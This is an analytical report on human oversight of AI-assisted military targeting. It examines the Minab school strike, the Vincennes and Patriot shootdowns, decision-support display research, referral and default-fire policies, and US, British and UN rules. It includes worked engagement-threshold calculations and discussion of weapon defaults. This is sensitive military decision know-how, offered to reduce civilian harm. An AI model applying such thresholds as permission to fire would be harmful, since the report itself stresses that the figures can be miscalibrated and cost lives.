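The press accounts agree most closely about the outdated data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and Albergotti notes that the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, attributes the failure to that missed note and to computer systems that didn't exchange data.

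Commanders also had more general warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. This is compatible with the story of the missed note, since commanders reportedly ignored the warnings, which gave them reason to look again, and never saw the note that could have told them what they would find.

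### A record that nobody updated

Bayes' rule could still have been useful here, even without live readings. If 2% of the sites on a target list changed use each year (an invented figure), a record that was correct when an analyst entered it would be about 90% likely to be correct after five years and 82% after ten. Under the 90% threshold from the ship example, a ten-year-old record would no longer justify an attack by itself. Someone reading a display that shows "naval base" without a date could not see this decline.

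One fresh look would have been very valuable and taken little effort compared with sending a fighter to inspect an unknown aircraft. Reviewers might not have taken one because, as Albergotti explains, they had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current images with older ones. If a reviewer noticed an anomaly, common practice was to send the target for computer analysis of the imagery, so this safeguard depended on someone first noticing what the analysis was supposed to find. It's unclear whether anyone requested the analysis.

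### The argument over AI's part

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information. His account dates from March, and much of it describes how officers normally handle such targets. They may have handled this one differently.

Later reporting gives the software a larger role. According to Outlook India, Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and stale imagery. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* reports that a Bloomberg investigation also cited a rushed process and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human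 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. If a human-made record lists a base and the software recommends attacking it, the software may have worked as designed. O'Connor reports that former officials take roughly this view of the AI systems in the war as a whole. Palantir's statement could then be true even if people relied on the recommendation too much. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but if that person read the same record as the software, they added no independent evidence.

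### An inquiry without published findings

Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school, and by March a preliminary investigation pointed to the United States. The Washington Post (2026) reported at the time that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. A general from outside US Central Command, which ran the war, led a fuller investigation and reportedly submitted a first version in April.

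Central Command then withheld the investigation's findings. An official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's other sources objected that commanders had never ordered a standard third stage of review, in which analysts examine all the available intelligence about a strike. The official answered that the investigation replaced that stage. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by late November, so the published explanations rest largely on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own organisations.

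According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Minab strike supports their view, if the press accounts are right. People were involved at several points in the process, and some of them had the authority and probably the time to stop the strike.

### Comparing the cases

In each case, information that could have prevented the deaths existed somewhere. The cases differ in how close it was to the person deciding.

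| Case | Missing fact | Where it was | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft was climbing | In the ship's own altitude data | About four minutes |
| Patriot, Tornado | The contact was friendly | With the Tornado's crew, not on the Patriot display | About one minute |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | The missile wasn't real, and "ready" meant "fire" | Partly in the battery's own settings | Minutes at most |
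| Minab | Part of the site was a school | In an analyst's note, newer images and public listings | A day or two in normal practice |

A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in some of these cases and done harm in others. If the Vincennes crew had relied more on Aegis, and had read the right track, they might have spared Flight 655. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already trusted its system completely. At Minab, the commanders seem to have trusted the same databases too much when they accepted a wrong entry about the site, and too little when they dismissed a correct warning about its age.

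The usual labels for these events are therefore slightly too simple. The Vincennes crew may simply have misread the data or asked about the wrong track, although commentators describe the case as distrust of correct data. "Acceptance of a wrong classification" describes the loss of the Tornado well, but a misunderstood order was just as important in the loss of the F/A-18. On the evidence so far, "approval of a stale target" is accurate for Minab.

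The four incidents show that trained people with the authority to refuse may still approve a terrible mistake, whether they have a minute or a day to decide. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens or to check the error rates measured in experiments. All four are American, and all are failures. If a Patriot operator stopped a launch against a friendly aircraft, or a targeting officer removed a school from the target list, there was no wreckage and probably no public inquiry. A sample of failures would look the same whether people catch half of the machine's mistakes or nearly all of them.

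Armed forces could learn more by also recording refusals and near misses, and by examining the effects of ordinary strikes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the human's or machine's answer afterwards. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

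## Which designs and procedures keep the human's judgement effective?

The crew of the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending, although its correct altitude was available on their own ship. The US Navy responded with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which studied how officers reason in such situations and designed a display to suit that reasoning.

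### Displays that show the evidence

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Earlier analyses had found that when such officers assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to ones they had met before, and another 12% involved building a story to explain what they saw. They chose their actions almost entirely (94%) by recognising which tactic fitted the rules of engagement. Few seem to have weighed probabilities, so a display that shows only a probability gives them little to reason with.

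In simulated coastal missions, officers made mistakes like those on the Vincennes. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a contact no matter what they learned later.

The display drew each contact's altitude and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's, so that officers didn't have to remember them. The revised version added an arrow for rising or falling altitude, much like the indicator Jaffe had wanted for Aegis. Alerts showed their age instead of the time they occurred, because that was what officers wanted to know. A target record that showed its age in the same way might have prompted someone to re-examine the school in Minab.

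Another panel, "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept it. For the aircraft at 79% in the invented example, the panel might list the three suspicious readings on one side and the commercial air lane on the other. If an analyst had thought to include the assumption that "the descent and the radar emission have separate causes", an operator who knew about the storm could reject it. That is hard to do when the display shows only a number or a list of readings.

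Eight experienced teams tested an earlier version. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual system and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, and more often took timely defensive action against imminent threats. They also spent less time asking one another for basic data.

These are good results for a small trial, but the researchers didn't report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. They also couldn't separate the effects of the panels. Officers rated the evidence panel helpful for avoiding mistaken engagements when data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they looked more often at the panels for quick assessment. The trial therefore gives stronger support for showing a contact's history than for listing the evidence.

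Later research in civilian settings also suggests that explanations have mixed effects. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to AI advice by measuring how far people followed the advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, perhaps because people relied on them without checking the advice. Questions that prompted reflection made people think more critically, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026), however, cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

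An explanation is most likely to help when the user knows something that exposes the error. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an image classifier that cannot determine whether a whaling ship is military or civilian. A heat map shows that the harpoon on the bow raised the military score. An officer who recognises the harpoon can dismiss it as evidence of a military ship, but one who mistook it for a gun would see the map as support for the military classification. This example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often heat maps help.

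A badly calibrated confidence figure can mislead people more than no figure. For the contact in the storm, a display could show two figures: 79% if the readings are independent and 49% if bad weather could explain both. These would take longer to read, but the operator would know to check whether the readings are independent.

### Judgement before advice

An operator who sees the machine's figure first may anchor on it. To counter this, the operator can record a judgement from the track data before the recommendation appears. Researchers often use this order in experiments, including the one at West Point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also state their confidence before and after seeing the advice.

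Having the operator report before seeing the display can also reduce the double counting that occurs when a report merely echoes the display. The software then has better grounds for treating the report as new evidence, but the report still adds little if the operator judged from the same descending path that the software has already counted.

The drawback is that people become attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. More confident participants were less likely to adopt its answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers allowed for who was right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people discounted advice far from their initial judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly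 disagreed with it.

Judging first therefore probably reduces automation bias somewhat but adds some algorithm aversion. This helps when most recommendations to engage are wrong, but does harm in a mass attack, when nearly all of them are right. In the earlier example, 49 of the 68 recommendations concerned harmless contacts, so judging first would probably help there.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the advice first. Judging first didn't eliminate over-reliance, which rose marginally under time pressure.

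A navy could hide the system's recommendation briefly for distant contacts, so that operators enter their own assessment first, and show it at once for close or very fast ones. An aircraft at 340 knots comes almost one nautical mile closer in ten seconds. A crew can usually accept a ten-second delay when the aircraft is far away, but not when the whole response to a ballistic missile has to fit into 9 to 20 seconds. The navy would also have to check that operators weren't entering "unknown" every time just to see the recommendation sooner.

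### Sending people the cases where they help most

An operator with too many contacts will examine all of them badly or some of them not at all. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives a method for choosing which contacts a person should see. For each contact, the software calculates the expected loss if the machine decides and the expected loss if a person does, given how accurate people are at a particular workload. The difference is the value of referring the contact. The software ranks the contacts by this value and repeats the calculation for different workloads to find the best number to refer.

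In their experiment, wrongly labelling a contact hostile had a loss of 8 units, and missing a hostile one a loss of 12. An operator who followed the instructions correctly would detect 87% of hostile contacts and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. With these figures, the calculation for three contacts is:

| Machine's probability of hostile | Expected loss if the machine decides | Expected loss if the operator decides | Value of referral |
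|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | –0.15 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | –1.10 |

The operator should judge only the doubtful contacts and leave the rest to the machine. When the machine estimates a 95% probability that a contact is hostile, asking the operator makes the decision less accurate, because operators miss 13% of hostile contacts. However, this method assumes that operators don't know the machine's estimate, and that they are as accurate on contacts that are hard for the machine to classify as on any others. The second assumption may fail for a contact such as an airliner descending through a storm, which may be hard for both to classify.

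Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and labelled contacts "hostile" or "non-hostile". They clicked on each contact to see details such as its speed, altitude and response to identification, and followed a printed decision tree. The machine used a simpler tree that detected 81% of hostile contacts but wrongly flagged 18% of non-hostile ones. A first experiment, with 18 valid participants, measured how accuracy changed as the load rose from six to 15 contacts in two minutes.

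In a second experiment, 14 other participants with valid data worked with two referral policies. The blind policy referred seven of the 30 contacts in each batch at random, while the informed policy used the ranking and rarely referred more than nine. The informed policy had a lower average loss, and the difference was far too consistent across participants to be chance. In separate simulations, the informed policy reduced the loss by at least 15%. Referring a fixed number of contacts, chosen by the ranking, did almost as well and kept the workload steady.

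The experiment is good evidence that choosing the right cases matters, but weaker evidence about military crews. The researchers discarded the data of ten of the 28 people in the first experiment because those ten had completed less than 55% of their tasks, but a navy would need to know how its slowest operators perform. Participants also had a written rule for every contact, so they were following a procedure more than exercising judgement.

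The machine gave the final label to every contact it didn't refer to an operator. If a ship's weapons acted on those labels, no human would be in the loop for them. A navy that requires approval for every engagement could still use the ranking to decide which recommendations an operator examines first and longest.

### When time runs out

In the same experiment, the system gave contacts that the participants hadn't reached a random label. Kaza and colleagues chose this for convenience and note that other applications could do something different. The choice makes a large difference at high workloads. With 15 contacts in two minutes and 12 seconds for each, an operator finishes ten and leaves five. If the operator makes no mistakes in following the tree, the results under three defaults would be:

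| Default for unfinished contacts | Hostile contacts labelled hostile | Harmless contacts labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 20% |
| Harmless | 58% | 3% |
| Hostile | 91% | 36% |

Near a civil air lane, a navy would probably choose "harmless" and hold fire. In missile defence, holding fire can be more dangerous. Suppose a missile that hits a base causes a loss of 100 units and a wasted interceptor causes a loss of 1. The engagement threshold is then about 1%, so a 30% chance that a track is a real missile easily justifies a launch.

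This calculation leaves out the risk that an interceptor launched at a false track will hit a friendly aircraft, as happened in the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. If the chance of that is one in ten, and losing the aircraft is as bad as losing the base, the threshold rises to about 10%. Launching at 30% is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin.

Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but considers a high level of automation necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. A force could therefore let the system fire by default on ballistic missiles and hold fire by default on aircraft, but the initial classification then becomes crucial. The Tornado's crew died because Patriot classified their aircraft as a missile, and a fire-by-default rule for missiles would have applied to it too. A force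 that uses separate defaults should require strong evidence before the system classifies a target as a missile.

Crews also have to know whether the system will fire or hold fire by default. Patriot units that put their launchers on standby were trying to make holding fire the default, but an order to ready the launchers undid this. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later modification, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This directly addresses the misunderstanding about the default, but a crew that doesn't consent in time will not intercept a real missile.

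A compiled decision tree already gives a best decision at every point where a crew might run out of time. The display should also show the time remaining and whether the weapon will fire or hold when time runs out, because an operator who has to remember the setting may remember it wrongly.

### Training with wrong advice

Before 2003, Patriot crews had learned to trust their system without question. The Defense Science Board later recommended training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cautions that a surprise soon becomes routine if crews see it repeatedly. A crew that has practised the Tornado incident ten times may learn to recognise only that incident. Drills in which the system gives wrong advice should therefore vary the error, using for example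 a misclassified friend, a false track or a prior from another theatre.

Drills with too much wrong advice could teach crews to distrust a system that is usually right. Suppose an operator notices a warning sign that is five times as likely when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. The chance that the recommendation is wrong is 83% if half of all recommendations are wrong, as they might be in a drill, but 21% if only 5% are wrong in service. Trainers can use frequent errors to teach crews what errors look like, but should then tell them the real rate and let them practise at that rate. Those drills have to be much longer to include several errors.

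Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance where it is likely to fail. This favours specific warnings, such as "the system often misclassifies aircraft that descend steeply towards the radar", over a general instruction to be careful. To give such warnings, a force has to test the system until it fails and tell its crews the results.

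Crews also need practice without the aid. Automation can filter out the cues beginners learn from, and an operator's judgement before seeing the advice adds little if the operator can't assess a track alone. Hawley and colleagues suspect that people may need to learn with less automation first, but treat this as a question for research.

All this takes time that the Army did not provide. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements after about eight months, compared with at least 31 months in Israel. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months to qualify. The longer programmes include much time in working units, and the comparison doesn't measure how well anyone performed.

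Some evidence suggests that better training is feasible. According to Armed Forces Journal, a demonstration that gave an operational Patriot unit repeated practice under expert instructors had positive results. The Army then let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, and it kept moving soldiers out of their posts before they became experts.

By 2017, Patriot crews were training on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's classifications. Hawley still reported similar mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The crews may have learned to handle the old incidents better than they learned the general skill of noticing when something is wrong. The West Point results don't show whether training can teach that skill, because they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of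 how the cadets were selected.

### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

An organisation's policies can encourage people to rely on a machine even if its training doesn't. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems have modes that range from manual identification to automatic firing that a human can stop. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions, and assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track even when Aegis could do so automatically.

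The Army's policy guards against slow reactions and the Navy's against blind trust, but neither prevented a disaster. The Navy's policy also didn't necessarily give the contact the benefit of the doubt. According to a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the electronic identification equipment might be faulty, so crews should send aircraft to look. If there was no time for that and no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews who doubted the equipment were therefore still expected to presume a threat when they couldn't check, which would not protect an airliner with a broken transponder.

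This comparison can't establish which policy causes fewer mistaken engagements, because there have been very few disasters and the two services use their systems in different surroundings. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it may not describe how that crew had learned to work.

The Navy changed its training afterwards. Hawley and colleagues report that, after more than ten years of research, it concluded that Aegis crews should practise adapting to ambiguous situations and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals. Such training seems more useful than deciding in general whether to trust people or machines, because the right amount of reliance on the machine differs between a missile salvo and a single aircraft near an air lane.

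### Records and corrections

Threats, software and crews change, so a force has to keep checking whether its safeguards still work. A useful record includes the operator's first judgement, what the display then showed, the final decision and what the contact proved to be. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this information to distinguish four outcomes:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
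|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect reliance on oneself |

If a person's first judgement agrees with the AI's advice, no one can tell from the record whether they relied on the AI. A navy that logged only recommendations and approvals couldn't tell in any case, because an operator who approved a correct recommendation might have reached the same view alone.

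The records also allow recalibration. In the storm example, the display shows 79%, but only 49% of such contacts are hostile. Of 20 such contacts, about ten would prove hostile instead of the expected 16. If the 79% were correct, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. At the rates in the example, a ship would need to meet about 2,600 contacts to find 20 with this rating. Detecting a smaller error, such as 85% instead of 90%, would take several hundred contacts with the same rating.

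The contacts' true identities may be harder to collect than the ratings. An airliner lands and appears in public records, while an unknown aircraft that turns away may never be identified. If analysts use only the contacts they can identify, they may conclude that the system exaggerates the danger when it doesn't.

Operators often know about an error before it shows up in the statistics. Officers in the TADMUS trial asked to be able to override the system's priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues explain that officers reach an intermediate conclusion about a contact and reason from it, so a display that keeps contradicting that conclusion hinders their reasoning.

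An override corrects the assessment of one contact, but the model will make the same mistake with the next. Operators also need a quick way to tell the analysts why they overrode the model, such as by marking a contact "bad weather on its route". The analysts can check this against other records and add a weather variable to the model. If every override changed the model immediately, one officer's misunderstanding could spread to other ships. The software should also label an override as the operator's opinion, so nobody later mistakes it for a sensor reading. Analysts should tell operators what they changed, because operators may stop sending corrections that seem to have no effect.

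### Several remedies at a military camp

A scenario by the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB combines several of these remedies. An officer protects a camp with two security perimeters. An airborne sensor detects a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching from the east, and software estimates how dangerous each is.

The display shows the software's confidence in its assessment and which features, such as speed and direction, contributed most to it. Confidence is high that the group consists of people, but low on whether they are playing, running or digging. The software therefore prompts the officer to gather more information instead of recommending force. The officer points two cameras at the contacts and sees children playing in the east and armed people on a truck in the south.

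The system recommends that local police escort the children away. When the truck turns towards the camp, its image blinks until the officer clicks to acknowledge the change. The system then recommends stronger measures against the truck. The system logs each click for later review. The officer can act before the system makes a recommendation, for example after a scout radios in, or wait for more evidence. Nothing happens to either group unless the officer orders it.

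The request for a closer look is the most convincing part of the design, because the cameras provide evidence that the first sensor could not. The clicks acknowledging updates are less convincing, because they don't show that the officer understood the update, and making them takes attention just as the truck is approaching. A log full of prompt acknowledgements could also make a hurried decision look careful to an investigator.

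The officer also sees the system's interpretation before recording their own. A small change would be to first show the camera image alone for a few seconds and ask the officer what the people are doing, at least while those people are still outside the inner perimeter.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB illustrate the scenario with mock-up screens and report no trial with users. In the scenario, the software gives uncertain results when it should and correct ones once the cameras are on. A useful trial would include cases in which the software, with high confidence, misidentifies a child's stick as a rifle or farm workers on a truck as fighters, and would measure how often officers notice the error before they order a response.

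## What do law and military policy require of the human?

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever equipment they use. They must reach certain conclusions about the target before attacking, but the law does not require a human to fire the weapon. Military policies and the drafts under discussion at the United Nations deal more directly with the machines. A useful test for all these rules is whether following them guarantees an informed decision by someone with relevant evidence, time to use it and the freedom to refuse, or only a record of approval.

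### Duties in an attack

Most of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. If in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a building such as a school is not in military use.

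"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with nine seconds is required to check far less than a targeting staff with two days. At Minab, reviewers would normally have had a day or more, so comparing a recent image with an old one seems to have been easily feasible.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The protocol's rules on attacks also mainly protect civilians on land, so they don't directly govern a ship that fires at an aircraft over the sea. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, contains a similar presumption for airliners. Neither presumption quite fits the invented example, because both apply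 to objects known to be normally civilian. The crew doesn't know what the aircraft is, so the duty to verify matters more for such a contact.

Commanders must also prevent violations by the people under their command, and may be criminally responsible if they had information that a violation was coming and did nothing feasible to stop it. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so a commander who approved a 90% threshold in good faith isn't a criminal just because one engagement in ten goes wrong. A commander who learns that the prior is out of date and leaves the system running has a much weaker defence.

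### Can a number satisfy the rule on doubt?

In the Galić case, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. A reasonable belief can be wrong, so the law allows attackers some doubt, but no treaty states how much.

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that it keeps the standard consistent. Crews guided only by the word "doubt" will each apply their own standard, which may shift late at night or after a week of attacks. A commander who puts a 90% threshold in writing sets one standard for every contact, and a lawyer can review it beforehand. Testers can also check the system's calibration.

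The threshold for firing in a decision model falls when the loss from holding fire rises, and in the earlier example of a mass attack it fell to 43%. Firing on an aircraft because holding fire has become riskier seems incompatible with presuming that the aircraft is civilian. The model's weighing of losses somewhat resembles proportionality, but proportionality can't make a doubtful target lawful because it concerns civilians who would be harmed in an attack on a lawful target.

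Some states read the rule more loosely. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. On that reading, danger to the ship carries some weight in the decision. But the protocol's other provisions, including the duty to verify, still apply under the declaration.

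A probability also doesn't show how thoroughly anyone has checked the contact. Suppose 100 contacts each reach 92%, just above the threshold, and a nearby fighter could make the visual check from the earlier example, which is positive for 95% of hostile aircraft and 2% of harmless ones. If the crew fires at once, it destroys all eight harmless aircraft. If it fires only after a positive check, it destroys 0.16 of them on average, but about five of the 92 hostile aircraft get through. When there is time for the check, the duty to do everything feasible requires it, even above the threshold. The full decision model also favors the check, which cuts the expected loss from 72 units to about 6, so it is a mistake to use the threshold without the rest of the model.

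Another objection is that a percentage describes a group, while the law protects individuals. A list of names that is 90% correct may include people whose only link to a militant is a similar pattern of phone use. One reply is that all identification works like this, since even a radar library only lists what usually produces a certain signal. I think this refutes the claim that statistical evidence is never good enough, but it doesn't excuse ignoring evidence about the particular person, such as a sign that the phone has changed hands.

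A force can therefore set a minimum probability for firing, such as 90%, but it can't treat reaching that minimum as permission to fire. The figure may be miscalibrated, the operator may have information that the model lacks, or the crew may be able to look again. The rule on doubt calls for an informed decision, because it depends on what the attacker knew and could have found out. A log of when someone pressed "approve" doesn't show what they knew or could have found out.

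### Precautions across the targeting cycle

American and NATO forces use a joint targeting cycle for planned strikes. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and match weapons to them, the commander decides, units carry out the strike, and analysts assess the result. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) are concerned that when decision-support software is used in this process, speed and automation bias can weaken the human judgement on which the duty of precaution depends.

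A rule that only puts a human at the last step would leave much of this problem unsolved. If software helped write the target's file and also estimated how many civilians live nearby, a commander who reads only those two documents before signing has verified nothing. The targeting cycle offers several earlier chances to check again, which a ship's crew under attack doesn't have.

Software may also make the legal duty stricter. If a program can compare a ten-year-old record with this week's imagery in a few seconds, the comparison is feasible, and a staff that doesn't run it will find the omission harder to defend.

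### How far the US directive reaches

Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon. The directive also sets some firmer requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks are exempt.

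The directive covers some decision-support software, depending on where the software is installed. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, so it covers a threat rating built into a ship's weapon system. Similar software at a headquarters, which produces a list of targets for other people to strike, is mostly not covered.

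The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. Congress still based its proposals on that version in June 2026, and in July Just Security argued that the directive's definitions needed updating. The department's later announcements were about organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for a new command for drones and robotic weapons to be operating. The milestones Vincent lists include career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but no new standard of human judgement.

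The directive makes an informed decision possible by addressing interfaces, training and tests, but it doesn't establish whether anyone made such a decision in a particular engagement.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate" more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safes that return control to a person. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to hold it back.

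If an airliner were destroyed, the records would help investigators find out which readings the software had used and how it had combined them. But without a record of the operator's first judgement, they still couldn't tell whether the operator had considered the approval or given it by reflex.

The proposed incident repository would cover near misses as well as failures, which would help reduce the combat record's bias towards disasters. The committee also wanted the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it is doubtful that the office could do this.

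It is less clear whether the framework survived negotiations. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no heading for it in the titles on procurement and on research and testing. Those titles do include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a repository for test data rather than incidents. The missing heading doesn't prove that negotiators dropped the framework, because a general rule on human judgement could appear in a later title. The short summary of the bill on the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA* page promotes autonomous systems and doesn't mention human control.

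### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to guarantee by law that a human has at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Before winning a contract, companies would also have to document how they tested their systems, whether the training data were representative, and the known ways the systems fail.

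ARI accepts that autonomous software can process more data than any staff, help commanders decide faster, and keep a drone working when an enemy jams its radio link. But it argues that speed, data volume and jamming also make errors hardest to catch. A classifier trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany, and may fail without warning. ARI also wants Congress to act soon, because adding human oversight becomes harder once forces depend on a system.

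The requirement to document failures is the stronger half of the proposal, since crews can use a specific warning. The proposed five-second minimum is very short. The cadets in the aircraft experiment had seven or ten seconds to look at one still picture, and the Israeli officer who reviewed Lavender's targets spent about 20 seconds on each. If the weapon fires when the five seconds run out, the human is only on the loop, with a short delay. An operator can't use the five seconds if the drone has lost its radio link, so the rule would need a waiver for the situation in which ARI finds autonomy most useful. The rule would secure a pause, which is necessary for an informed decision but far from sufficient.

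The Pentagon has been moving the other way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", and ARI describes the department as having concluded that delay is worse than moving before it has resolved questions of safety and oversight. The case for flexibility is strongest when the alternative is a rule that sets a fixed number of seconds for every decision. Five seconds could use up more than half of the time a crew has to respond to a ballistic missile, but it is trivial for a planned strike. That objection does not apply to requiring commanders to state how long a decision needs with each system and to test whether operators can make it well in that time.

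### British policy

Britain's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, explains that this can mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. Like the American standard, the British one doesn't require a person to approve each engagement.

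*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), from the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans, and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure makes it hard to judge whether human involvement is "appropriate", because a force that doesn't find out whom it killed can't tell how often its operators approve wrong recommendations, or whether a stated probability of 90% should really be 70%. Its records could show that a human was involved in every engagement without showing that the involvement did any good.

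### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where one country can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass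 half full or half empty.

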